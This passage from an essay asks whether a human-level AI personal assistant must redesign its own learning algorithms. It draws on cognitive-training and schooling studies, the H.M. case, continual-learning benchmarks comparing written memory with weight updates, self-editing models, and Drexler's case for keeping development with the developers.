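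MIRI's reply compares culture with light. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly without visual input in childhood, but the light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. A species tends to evolve genes that rely on whatever is always present, and human children have always grown up among other people. Their need for culture is therefore little evidence of how much of their ability comes from it. The reply also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Human masters learn from many past games and from stronger players, whereas AlphaGo Zero reached a far higher level in three days by playing against itself.

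The comparison with light seems sound, but Go is a poor model for office work. Go has fixed rules, and the program could compute whether it had won. An assistant does need culture to learn conventions, because playing against itself could not teach it that a client expects a handwritten card, or that "end of day" means six o'clock in one office and midnight in another.

An assistant doesn't have to create the culture, though. Human assistants learn methods that other people worked out, and many of these methods are in the text that companies use to train language models. When a new tax form or booking site appears, the assistant has to gain a new skill or new knowledge to use it. The rewriting that happens through culture takes millions of people and many generations, so it can't be something each person has to do alone.

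This answer depends on the empirical assumption that culture gives people content, such as facts and procedures, without changing how they think and learn.

### Training the general machinery

If people could improve their general mental machinery, the improvement should show up when they practise. The most thoroughly studied attempt is the training of *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. People typically practise demanding memory tasks on a computer. Psychologists then look for *near transfer*, meaning better performance on other memory tasks, and *far transfer*, meaning better performance on quite different tasks, such as reasoning or arithmetic. Because so many abilities depend on working memory, improving it should produce far transfer.

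Melby-Lervag, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, combined 145 experimental comparisons from 87 publications. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* gives the approximate effect sizes in standard deviations, compared with control groups that did some other activity.

| What researchers measured after training | Approximate gain |
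|---|---|
| The trained tasks, or very similar ones | 0.8 |
| Other working-memory tasks | 0.3 |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | less than 0.1 |

Melby-Lervag and colleagues also found that studies with bigger gains in working memory did not have bigger gains in other mental abilities. If better working memory improved thinking in general, the two should have risen together.

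Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, then combined whole meta-analyses and added other activities reputed to sharpen the mind, including music lessons, chess, video games and games that involve exercise. Their largest analysis of far transfer used 233 effect estimates. After they corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect was zero and did not vary between types of training or between children and adults. They concluded that the failure of trained skills to generalise is "an invariant of human cognition".

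"Invariant" is a strong word for this evidence. The typical study had about 20 people in each group, and Sala and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a realistic effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take around 175. The training is also short. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* mentions totals of 10 and 12 hours, and so little practice seems unlikely to change something as broad and stable as general reasoning. *Near and far transfer* disputes the null result for music, arguing that the earlier analysis left out some near-transfer results for one set of studies but not the other. A reanalysis of the same data gave a significant positive effect.

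The best counter-evidence is a randomised trial in schools. Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children’s Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, built memory training into ordinary lessons for children aged six and seven. The training substantially improved the children's working memory, and it also improved their geometry, their scores on a reasoning test and their ability to hold back impulsive responses. In an earlier version of the paper, Berger and colleagues (2020) reported that these wider benefits took 12 to 13 months to become fully visible. Three to four years after the training, the children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track in secondary school.

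This trial makes it hard to maintain that general abilities never respond to training. The benefit may have been delayed because slightly better memory helped the children learn more from each later lesson, so that their gains grew over time. But a larger working memory is not necessarily a new way of thinking, and the children improved by doing exercises that the researchers had designed for them.

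Where training does help adults, some of the gains may come from strategies that work only for certain tasks, according to *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?*. For example, learning to group digits into dates, which counts as acquiring a skill on the five-level scale, helps someone repeat a longer list of numbers but doesn't help with a list of faces.

These studies support the claim that people, especially adults, can't easily improve their general mental abilities by practising them. They don't rule out that people write new algorithms for particular tasks, and a few hours of training can't show what years of it would do.

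### Twelve years of lessons

School provides those years, but the simple correlation between education and intelligence can't show whether school raises intelligence, because children who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 28 studies that each had some way around this problem, with 615,812 participants in total. They used an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

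| Design | How it separates schooling from prior ability | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | Adjusts for people's scores before their education diverged | 1.2 |
| Change of policy | Uses laws that made some children stay in school longer | 2.1 |
| Cutoff date | Compares children of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 |

A Norwegian reform shows how the policy studies work. Between 1955 and 1972, the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but local areas made the change at different times. Men took an intelligence test when they entered military service at 19, so researchers could compare scores from areas with and without the longer schooling. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, each extra year raised scores by an estimated 3.7 points, based on data from more than 100,000 men.

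Each design has a weakness. The cutoff studies produce the largest figure, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that had checked whether the gain lasts into adulthood. Their gains were also larger on tests of material that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8). In the studies that adjust for earlier scores, if the first test is unreliable, the adjustment removes only part of the difference in ability that was already there, and the rest is wrongly counted as an effect of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises the possibility that higher education has no real effect.

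There is good evidence that basic schooling improves mental abilities, including the kinds that memory training mostly failed to improve. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, used the cutoff method with 6,567 children aged nine to eleven and found that schooling raised working memory and reasoning as well as knowledge. The argument from human minds would therefore be wrong if it assumed that people's minds stay as they were at birth.

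It is less clear what the lessons change. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether education improves a general ability or a collection of specific skills, because nearly all their studies used specific tests. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, pupils may acquire better strategies and become better at taking tests, or the mental effort may stimulate changes in the brain. Sala and colleagues lean towards specific skills, on the theory that learning carries over between tasks only as far as they share features. Under either explanation, pupils improve through ordinary learning from a curriculum that other people wrote.

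Many new assistants train for three months or less. If office work raised IQ as much as school does, three months would add between about 0.3 and 1.3 points, depending on the estimate. The improvement that employers see in a new assistant must therefore come almost entirely from something else, and the obvious candidate is knowledge of the employer and the job.

### A second learning algorithm in the brain

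A theory from neuroscience complicates the idea that people's learning algorithms stay fixed. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed that the brain has two learning processes, one of which creates the other. The slower process adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for planning. It relies on dopamine, a chemical that signals when a reward is better or worse than expected. After many related tasks, these adjustments produce a pattern of activity that is itself a learning algorithm. This second algorithm learns within a few trials, without further changes to the connections.

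Their model was an artificial neural network whose activity at each moment depends partly on its activity a moment earlier:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁; *θ*).

Here *h* is the network's activity, *o* is what it observes, *a* is its last action, *r* is the reward that followed, and *θ* is its connection strengths. The slow process changes *θ* over many tasks. Within a task, *θ* can stay constant because *h* holds a running record of the network's actions and their results.

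The researchers trained such networks on series of gambling problems, each with two options that paid out at different unknown rates. They then froze the connections, so that only the networks' activity could change, and gave them new problems. The networks still tried both options for a while and then settled on the better one. The model also reproduced a famous result from the 1940s, in which Harry Harlow repeatedly gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. At first the monkeys needed many trials to learn which object to pick. After hundreds of different pairs, they had learned how to learn this kind of problem and needed only one trial. If the first object they picked was wrong, they switched to the other and stuck with it.

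These simulations match what animals do, which makes the theory plausible but doesn't prove that the brain works this way. If it does, people acquire new learning algorithms after birth without redesigning the slow dopamine process that produces them. In the notation *A*′ = *U*(*A*, *e*), that process is *U*, which never changes in the theory. The fast algorithm is part of *A*, the state that *U* has produced. An experienced monkey can learn more than a new one from the same experience *e* because their *A* differs, even though both have the same *U*.

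The slow process resembles Clune's outer process, except that in the brain both processes belong to one individual and continue through life. But the monkey's new learning algorithm emerges from a great deal of practice under a fixed rule, not from the monkey inspecting its old algorithm, finding a fault and writing a better one.

### Learning as programming

Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi (2020) offer a more direct challenge in *The Child as Hacker*. They start from the view that much of what people know takes the form of something like computer programs, which would make learning a kind of programming. They compare children to hackers, in the older sense of people who enjoy improving code. Hackers fix errors, but they also have many techniques for making code faster, shorter, clearer, more general or more elegant. The theory is that children likewise keep reworking what they know in pursuit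 of many different goals.

Early arithmetic is an example. To add 2 and 5, a small child may count out two fingers, count out five more and then count all seven. Later the child may start at two and count up five steps, and later still start at five and count up only two. All three procedures give the right answer, but the last is the quickest, and some children find it without being taught. By any ordinary standard, these children have replaced one algorithm with a better one.

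Adults do this at work too. An assistant might book each leg of a trip as the employer mentions it, then realise that it is better to set the meeting times first and fit the flights around them. If this counts as "redesigning one's own algorithms", people do it all the time, and the argument from human minds fails as stated.

A defender of the argument has two replies. The more cautious one is that Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi propose a way of thinking about learning that fits what children do, but this fit doesn't show that a brain contains anything like source code. That is fair but not enough, because children do change their methods, however the brain stores the change.

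The better reply is to accept that people write and revise procedures, and to narrow the premise to the claim that they do not redesign the basic process by which they do so. The child who finds a faster way to add has a new procedure in *A*, but the ability that found it, *U*, is the same as before. People can also improve that ability to some extent by picking up habits, such as checking an answer in a second way or trying a simpler case first, that help them find further procedures. This is a modest form of recursive self-improvement, but people learn these habits through the same basic process as everything else.

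This restatement means giving up the claim that a competent assistant can manage without writing new algorithms of any kind. The human example therefore doesn't support an assistant that could only follow stored instructions and never devise a better procedure. It still supports the claim that an assistant doesn't need to change its learning algorithm, and a fixed design, as defined here, already allows an assistant to write and improve its own skills.

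### Ways of thinking that people learn from each other

Most researchers accept that culture provides many of the facts and skills that the mind works on. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture also builds some of the mental mechanisms that work on them. Children acquire these mechanisms, which Heyes calls *cognitive gadgets*, from the people around them. Heyes's examples include imitation, language and the ability to work out what other people think.

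Reading is the model case. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for people to have evolved a special brain mechanism for reading. Yet a practised reader can't look at a familiar word without reading it. Lessons and practice have produced something that works like a built-in mechanism. Heyes thinks the other gadgets develop similarly, though usually without formal lessons.

If Heyes is right, this seriously threatens the argument, because some gadgets are ways of learning. A child who learns to imitate has a new way to pick up skills, and one who learns to read can learn from people who died centuries ago. Yudkowsky's description of human history as a constant brain working on a growing stock of knowledge would no longer be accurate, because the knowledge would also have improved people's ability to learn.

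How much of this is true is still disputed. Tomasik notes that some scholars, following Noam Chomsky, believe language depends essentially on genetic hard-wiring. If they are right, one of the most important items comes off Heyes's list. Reading's place on the list is secure, but that doesn't show that imitation or an understanding of other minds has the same origin.

Even if Heyes is right about all of them, the theory still has a fixed foundation. Children can acquire gadgets because they inherit what Heyes calls a starter kit: a sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and powerful general abilities to learn associations and control their own behaviour. The parts of this kit build the gadgets but are not gadgets themselves. Individuals learn their gadgets from parents, teachers and friends rather than designing them, and better versions spread through a population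 over generations.

People learn to talk, imitate and read long before they work as assistants. A software company could likewise give an assistant equivalent abilities before release, by training it on what people have written and done. Heyes's theory would then be a reason to expect that a good assistant needs extensive training, and perhaps better learning methods than it has now, but not that it will invent those methods after release.

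### The levels at which people change themselves

People plainly change at the two shallowest levels. They improvise a plan for a single errand and then forget it, much as a program might be written for one request and then discarded (level 1). They also remember facts, keep notes and work out reusable procedures (level 2). A human assistant to the parent with the school run would need to do no more than this. After one complaint, the assistant would remember to keep early mornings free and would probably start asking about other family commitments.

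The harness (level 3) has no exact human counterpart, but a human assistant's calendar, inbox rules, checklists and filing system do a similar job. Assistants rearrange these constantly, and looking for better office procedures is part of the occupation. So the human example gives no reason to stop a software assistant from adjusting its own tools and routines. It does suggest that the software needn't be able to repair everything, since human assistants leave the phone system to technicians. People also can't edit the comparable machinery in their heads, which directs attention and retrieves memories, though they can learn useful habits.

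Lasting learning in a brain changes the connections between neurons, which are the brain's closest equivalent to weights (level 4). This happens throughout life, mostly without a conscious decision. A human assistant who has worked with the same employer for a year often knows which invitation to decline without checking a note or being able to state a rule. People differ most from current software assistants at this level, because the software's weights are mostly fixed.

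The deepest level, level 5, covers the learning algorithm and the architecture. People do acquire better ways to learn, such as study habits, reading and perhaps the fast learning algorithm that Wang and colleagues describe. But ordinary learning can produce all of these and store them in memory, skills or connections. There is no good evidence that anyone has deliberately replaced the basic process that produces them, and employers don't ask assistants to do so.

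## The case for lasting learning without rewriting

A human assistant's brain keeps changing on the job, while a software assistant's weights mostly stay as they were at release. Some researchers and users think this difference keeps language models from replacing an employee. In their view, an assistant has to keep learning after release, but its code and learning algorithm can stay the same.

Such an assistant still has a fixed design. But people who hold this view think a capable model with good tools also needs lasting learning, and they disagree about whether written notes can provide it.

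### Editors who improve and models that don't

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), host Dwarkesh Patel described spending over a hundred hours trying to build small tools with language models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten and kept paying a person to rewrite the transcripts, even though short tasks with text as both input and output ought to suit a language model well.

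Patel thought the problem was that the models didn't get better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked, what excited Patel and how to save time. With a model, he could only adjust the instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving notes on what went wrong to the next pupil, who has never played. No pupil would learn to play just by reading the notes, however good they became.

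The models did learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its early paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. The improvement disappeared when the session ended. Session summaries helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo a hard-won improvement to the code because the summary left out the reason for it.

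The saxophone comparison understates a little how much written notes can teach. A language model that reads about Patel's audience can already write, so it is more like a professional musician who gets a page about how this band likes to play. A lot of what a new personal assistant has to learn would fit on such a page, including the employer's preferred airlines and seats and the details of the school run. The saxophone comparison works better for things that are hard to put into words, such as the tone in which an employer turns down an old friend.

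Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that learning on the job was very useful, but that other problems, such as confusion, were holding the models back on most tasks. He guessed that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models can do this too, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example. Greenblatt considered these differences of degree, and suspected that simple additional training would have solved Patel's podcast problems if anyone had offered it as an easy feature.

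Patel's essay describes one user's experience with the models of early 2025, and his rating is out of date. His argument doesn't depend on the rating, though, because a model that started at eight out of ten and stayed there could still fall behind an editor who kept improving. The argument also doesn't require self-rewriting, because Patel only wanted a model that learns from feedback. He saw no obvious way to add this ability to existing models, and in a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast he expected it to arrive gradually.

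### Learning from a stream of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), made a more ambitious version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They complained that language models mostly interact in short episodes and carry little or nothing from one to the next. They wanted agents to have a single stream of experience lasting years. A health agent, for instance, could track someone's sleep and diet for months and change its advice based on what worked.

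Silver and Sutton also wanted rewards to come from consequences. Experts now often judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton would rather have the user bake the cake and report whether it was tasty. For a personal assistant, the reward might depend on whether the user had to rebook a flight.

Silver and Sutton were mainly thinking of superhuman ability. They accepted that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", which is most of what a human-level assistant needs. Their example of learning from experience, AlphaProof, is also very different from office work. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more, using a formal proving system to check them. An assistant has no such system to check how it handles a dinner invitation, and its user may complain only a few times a year.

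They asked for less rewriting than their title suggests. They believed current technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. In a footnote, they allowed the agent to adapt by any means, whether by changing its weights or by learning in context.

### A man who could not form new memories

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., is a rare example of intelligence without the usual kind of lasting learning. In 1953 a surgeon, William Scoville, removed tissue from both temporal lobes of Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. After that, Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. Yet he scored above average on an IQ test two years after the surgery, and he could hold a conversation or keep a number in mind as long as nothing distracted him.

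H.M. later had a sheltered job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays. He could do the work but couldn't describe the job or the workplace to the psychologists who studied him. Someone with his condition working as an executive's assistant could probably write a polite refusal or check the sums on an expense claim. But they would ask about the executive's preferred airline every morning and never learn which callers to put through. General intelligence is therefore not enough to meet the human standard.

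H.M. could still learn some skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering that he had done it before. A language model with frozen weights and a good notes file has nearly the opposite problem. It can have a record of every booking it has made, but practice doesn't improve its underlying skill. How much this matters depends on how much of an assistant's job is hard to write down. H.M.'s case isn't enough to settle that, particularly because brains and language models store information so differently.

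### What researchers said in 2026

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes the bluntest case that a model's weights must change. Notes, skill files and retrieved documents change what the model reads without changing the model. The context window limits how much of this text the model can use at once, whereas the capacity of the weights grows with the size of the network. Voyager, the Minecraft agent with a growing library of programs, still relied on its frozen model to combine them in new ways. The paper concedes that people use notes because nobody has found a reliable way to keep updating weights.

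Part of this is an argument about the word "memory", and a user who wants no early flights won't care where the assistant stores that preference. The points about capacity and new combinations are more serious, and experiments can test them.

Others want both kinds of storage. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) proposed that an agent should learn quickly through its context, with a working memory and a long-term memory, and change its weights only occasionally. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how the field once assumed that learning meant training the weights, but now treats the harness as another place where a system can accumulate ability. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) also counts lasting updates in either place.

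### How written memory works, and where it fails

An assistant with written memory writes a note after a task, stores it, retrieves it before a later task and reads it with the new request.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes four corresponding gates: preservation, access, utilisation and effect. For the parent with the school run, the note about early flights must survive in the file, the harness must find it when the user asks for a flight, the model must act on it, and the booking must be better as a result. If a test only asks the assistant for the time of the school run, it covers the first two gates but provides little evidence about the others. The paper also concludes that current agents can't reliably improve over long periods of use.

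*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect directly. In one of its six tests, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars, so an agent that remembers what it has worked out can use fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables change and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

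To separate learning from ability, the researchers also ran each system with no access to its earlier tasks. Their measure of learning is

*g* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀),

where *r*₁ is the average score with experience, *r*₀ is the score of the same system starting fresh every time, and *r*ₘₐₓ is the best possible score. If a system scores 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, then *g* is 0.25. It has achieved a quarter of the improvement open to it.

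The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window, used the simplest method and scored 25.4%. The same model scored 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, scored 8.6% and cost more than any other. The models often kept wrong conclusions they had drawn early on, even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

These tests suggest that notes may not be enough. Keeping everything worked best, but an assistant with months of email and bookings will eventually run out of room. It then has to select or summarise, which lost much of the benefit in these tests.

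Tidying an assistant's notes can even make them less useful, according to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026). In one set of results, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 18 with no memory and 47 with summaries of all its past attempts. It scored 40 when a language model chose which summaries to keep as they arrived, and only 23 with a method that condenses experience into reusable workflows. Condensing sometimes helps, though. GPT-5-Mini scored 59 with the workflow method, against 53 with the full set of summaries.

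### How a model's weights change in use

Changing the weights usually means continuing the training that produced the model, with the user's tasks as the material. The system first turns an experience *e* into something it can learn from, such as a corrected answer or a set of attempts with scores. It then computes a *loss*, *L*(*θ*; *e*), a number that is high when the present weights *θ* fit the experience badly. The *gradient* of the loss, ∇*L*, shows how a small change in each weight would affect that number. The system moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it:

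*θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*; *e*).

Here *η* is the *learning rate*, which sets the step size. After many steps, the system saves the updated weights and uses them for later tasks. Researchers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small *adapter*, an extra set of weights whose effect is added to that of the originals. Training an adapter takes less compute and is easier to undo.

A user's assistant could do this every night. A commenter on Patel's essay described a gradual version in which a company adds a training run every week, and later every day, on data that increasingly comes from real work. The rule for updating the weights would stay the same.

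The trouble is that the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose *g*ₙ is the gradient for the new lesson and *g*ₒ is the gradient for something the model already does well. For a small step, the loss on the old task becomes approximately

*L*ₒ(*θ*′) ≈ *L*ₒ(*θ*) − *η*(*g*ₒ · *g*ₙ).

If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the old task improves too, but if they conflict, the product is negative and the old task gets worse. For example, with two weights, *g*ₙ = (1, 2), *g*ₒ = (1, −2) and *η* = 0.1, the product is 1 − 4 = −3, so the loss on the old task rises by about 0.3. The update doesn't correct this, because the new examples contain no information about the old task. Researchers call the result *catastrophic forgetting*.

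An assistant that trains on the parent's complaints might learn to avoid early flights but also start refusing early trains for a colleague who likes them. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing old examples into the training, penalising the model for drifting from its earlier answers, or testing each update before accepting it. All of these methods have drawbacks. A strong penalty, for example, makes it harder for the assistant to learn that the school run has ended.

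### Models that direct their own updates

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. The system trains an adapter on these statements, then asks the model questions about the passage without showing it the text again. In an outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that leads to better answers.

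| Training material for a single passage | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| Statements by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% |
| The model's own statements, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

Training on the raw passage did almost nothing, so a system trained on a user's raw emails might learn very little. But the researchers had chosen passages that the model could fully understand in its context window. For a single fact about a user, a note would have been more reliable and taken less computation.

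As SEAL learned one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages also gradually got worse, though they didn't collapse. *STABLE* (2025) traces this forgetting to the lack of any check on which updates SEAL accepts, and adds a gate that can reject an update or scale it down. Testing a single update took SEAL 30 to 45 seconds, and its outer loop needed questions with known answers, which users don't supply when they give an assistant a task.

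SEAL comes close to the border between learning and rewriting. In a separate test on visual puzzles, the model chose its own learning rate and number of passes through the training data, so it controlled a small part of its learning procedure. Zweiger and colleagues still wrote the procedure, including the list of options the model chose from.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) went further in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* by removing the training step. They gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems, and tools for running itself. The model could not compute gradients, but it could read its own internal activity, write code that changed its weights, and compare the edited version with the original on practice problems.

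In its eight main sessions, the model withdrew its changes five times and submitted them three times. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Among smaller models in the same family, the one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 4 billion made edits that broke it in every test, then withdrew its changes. The one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

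The experiment shows that a model can improve its weights by reasoning about them, but it provides little evidence about learning on the job. The model often failed because it repeated itself until it reached the limit on answer length. The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and afterwards fewer answers reached that limit. The edit fixed a general fault but taught the model nothing about any particular person or office.

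Fan and colleagues consider such editing a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement. Since the model's own reasoning determines how its weights change, a better model might make better edits. But every session started from the original weights, and each accepted edit replaced the previous one, so no edited model edited itself. The experiment therefore did not test recursion or whether knowledge accumulates over time.

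### Notes forget too

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, and found forgetting both when learning was stored in the model's weights and when it was stored in written notes. When a method called GEPA rewrote the model's instructions to suit financial questions, accuracy rose by almost 40%. Nearly all of that gain was gone after GEPA rewrote the instructions for biology, because the new instructions had displaced the old ones.

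A second test used facts from Wikipedia, some of which had changed from month to month and some of which had not. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the correct ones. GEPA learned the new facts best, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier answers, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on the same unchanged facts. Yet SDFT had been the only method to finish a series of three unrelated subjects at or above its starting level in all of them, so a method that protects old knowledge in one setting can apparently damage it in another.

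Harrington and colleagues concluded that changing prompts alone isn't enough in most of the situations they tested. The results are less clear for the test closest to an assistant's work, in which an agent had to carry out chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A written playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% for a model with 32 billion weights. Training on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised it from zero to 40.0% for a model with 8 billion weights. Because the models and the lessons both differed, we can't tell from these figures whether the playbook or the training worked better.

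### A direct comparison

A fair comparison of notes and weights needs the same model, the same tasks in the same order and the same feedback. It should score each task before the agent learns from it, and include a copy that never learns. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) met all these conditions in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, a study at Apple that used a model with 9 billion weights and 109 tasks from four environments. They ran each series of tasks in five different orders.

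The agent learned in context by keeping records of its past attempts in the context window. It learned in weights by training an adapter with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above their average. The table gives success rates and, for learning in context, shows the method that did best overall.

| Environment | No learning | Weights | Context | Both |
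|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Using apps to manage files | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Correcting database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Learning through context alone produced a much larger average gain than learning through weight updates alone, and using both was slightly better still. On the app tasks, which are closest to a personal assistant's work, adding weight updates to the best context method seemed to lower success a little, though the difference is within the uncertainty of the results. A different way of training the weights, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the feedback, did slightly worse on average than no learning at all.

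When the agent could read past attempts, it stopped looking up things it already knew, but it also skipped checks that the new task needed. Adding reinforcement learning restored some of this checking across the four environments while keeping the time saved on look-ups. In one example, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. The agent that learned only in context asked the three roommates for $31.25 each and finished. The agent whose weights were also trained worked out the correct share, $29.75, and read the requests back before finishing. Perhaps notes are better for supplying facts about a workplace, and training is better for building habits.

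The ranking doesn't hold on every task. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found that on one adversarial task, weight updates carried over better to later situations and caused less forgetting than learning in context. Mirtaheri and colleagues also used a fairly small model and short series of 21 to 44 tasks. Their agent made 16 attempts at a time at each task, and an automatic grader scored them. When a real assistant books a flight, it can't make 16 bookings to find out which one the user prefers.

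None of these comparisons follows one person for months. In a test that did, each assistant would get one chance at most of the errands and receive only occasional complaints, and the user's preferences would change without notice. Both methods would need the same amount of computing and regular checks for damage to older abilities. If the assistant that keeps notes stopped improving after a few weeks while the one whose weights change kept improving, Patel's doubts about written summaries would look justified. But that result wouldn't show that an assistant has to rewrite its own learning algorithm, because both assistants could have learned by rules their developers wrote before the test began.

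## The case for leaving new algorithms to the developers

Suppose an assistant can't keep improving through its first year without a learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet. A company could find the algorithm, test it and send it to every user in an update, so the assistant wouldn't have to invent it. People who hold this view can accept nearly everything that supporters of self-rewriting say about the faults of present software, but they think the developers should do the rewriting.

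### Development apart from the product

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought of AI as a set of services. Translating a letter is one service, designing an aircraft is another, and developing new services can be one more. He objected to a common picture of advanced AI as a single program that acts in the world and also keeps redesigning itself.

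A program that translates letters doesn't need to know how to build translation programs, and the machinery for building them would only be a burden. Developers working separately can spend far more computing power and time on improving the program than any one letter would justify. They can also test the finished version at length, because it won't change by itself after release.

Drexler's proposal keeps learning but moves it from the individual product to the developers, who combine the experience of many copies and send every copy the improved version. Drexler gave the example of Tesla, which was making about 100,000 cars a year with the hardware needed for self-driving. Each car's experience could help train the software for all of them. *N* copies collect a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one copy would need, and each bears 1/*N* of the training cost. Suppose an unusual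 visa rule causes each user's assistant to make a mistake about once in ten years. An assistant that learned only from its own user would take about a decade to encounter the problem, but a company with 3,650 users would see it about once a day.

Drexler claimed that agents able to redesign themselves "lose their instrumental value even as their implementation becomes more accessible". Such an agent would have to be good at developing AI. Less capable systems with some of that skill would come first, and developers would use them for ordinary development. By the time anyone could build the self-redesigning agent, developers would already have its most useful skill, along with pooled data and a way to test each version before release. Building that skill into the product as well would therefore add little.

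Drexler saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system for radically different tasks, but current assistants depend on a general language model that can write letters, plan trips and program. Companies still develop that model centrally and release it in fixed versions, so the separation between development and product has held up better than his forecast about the products themselves.

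### AI's share of the work in 2026

In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander supposed that automating every part of AI research would be "a weird idiosyncratic project" and nobody's first choice. Drexler had expected it to follow naturally from automating everything else. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

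Programming has changed fastest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat high. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

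The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence that it can help to supply new algorithms, since someone can write code all day without inventing one. A research project at Anthropic gives better evidence. It asked Claude-powered agents how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

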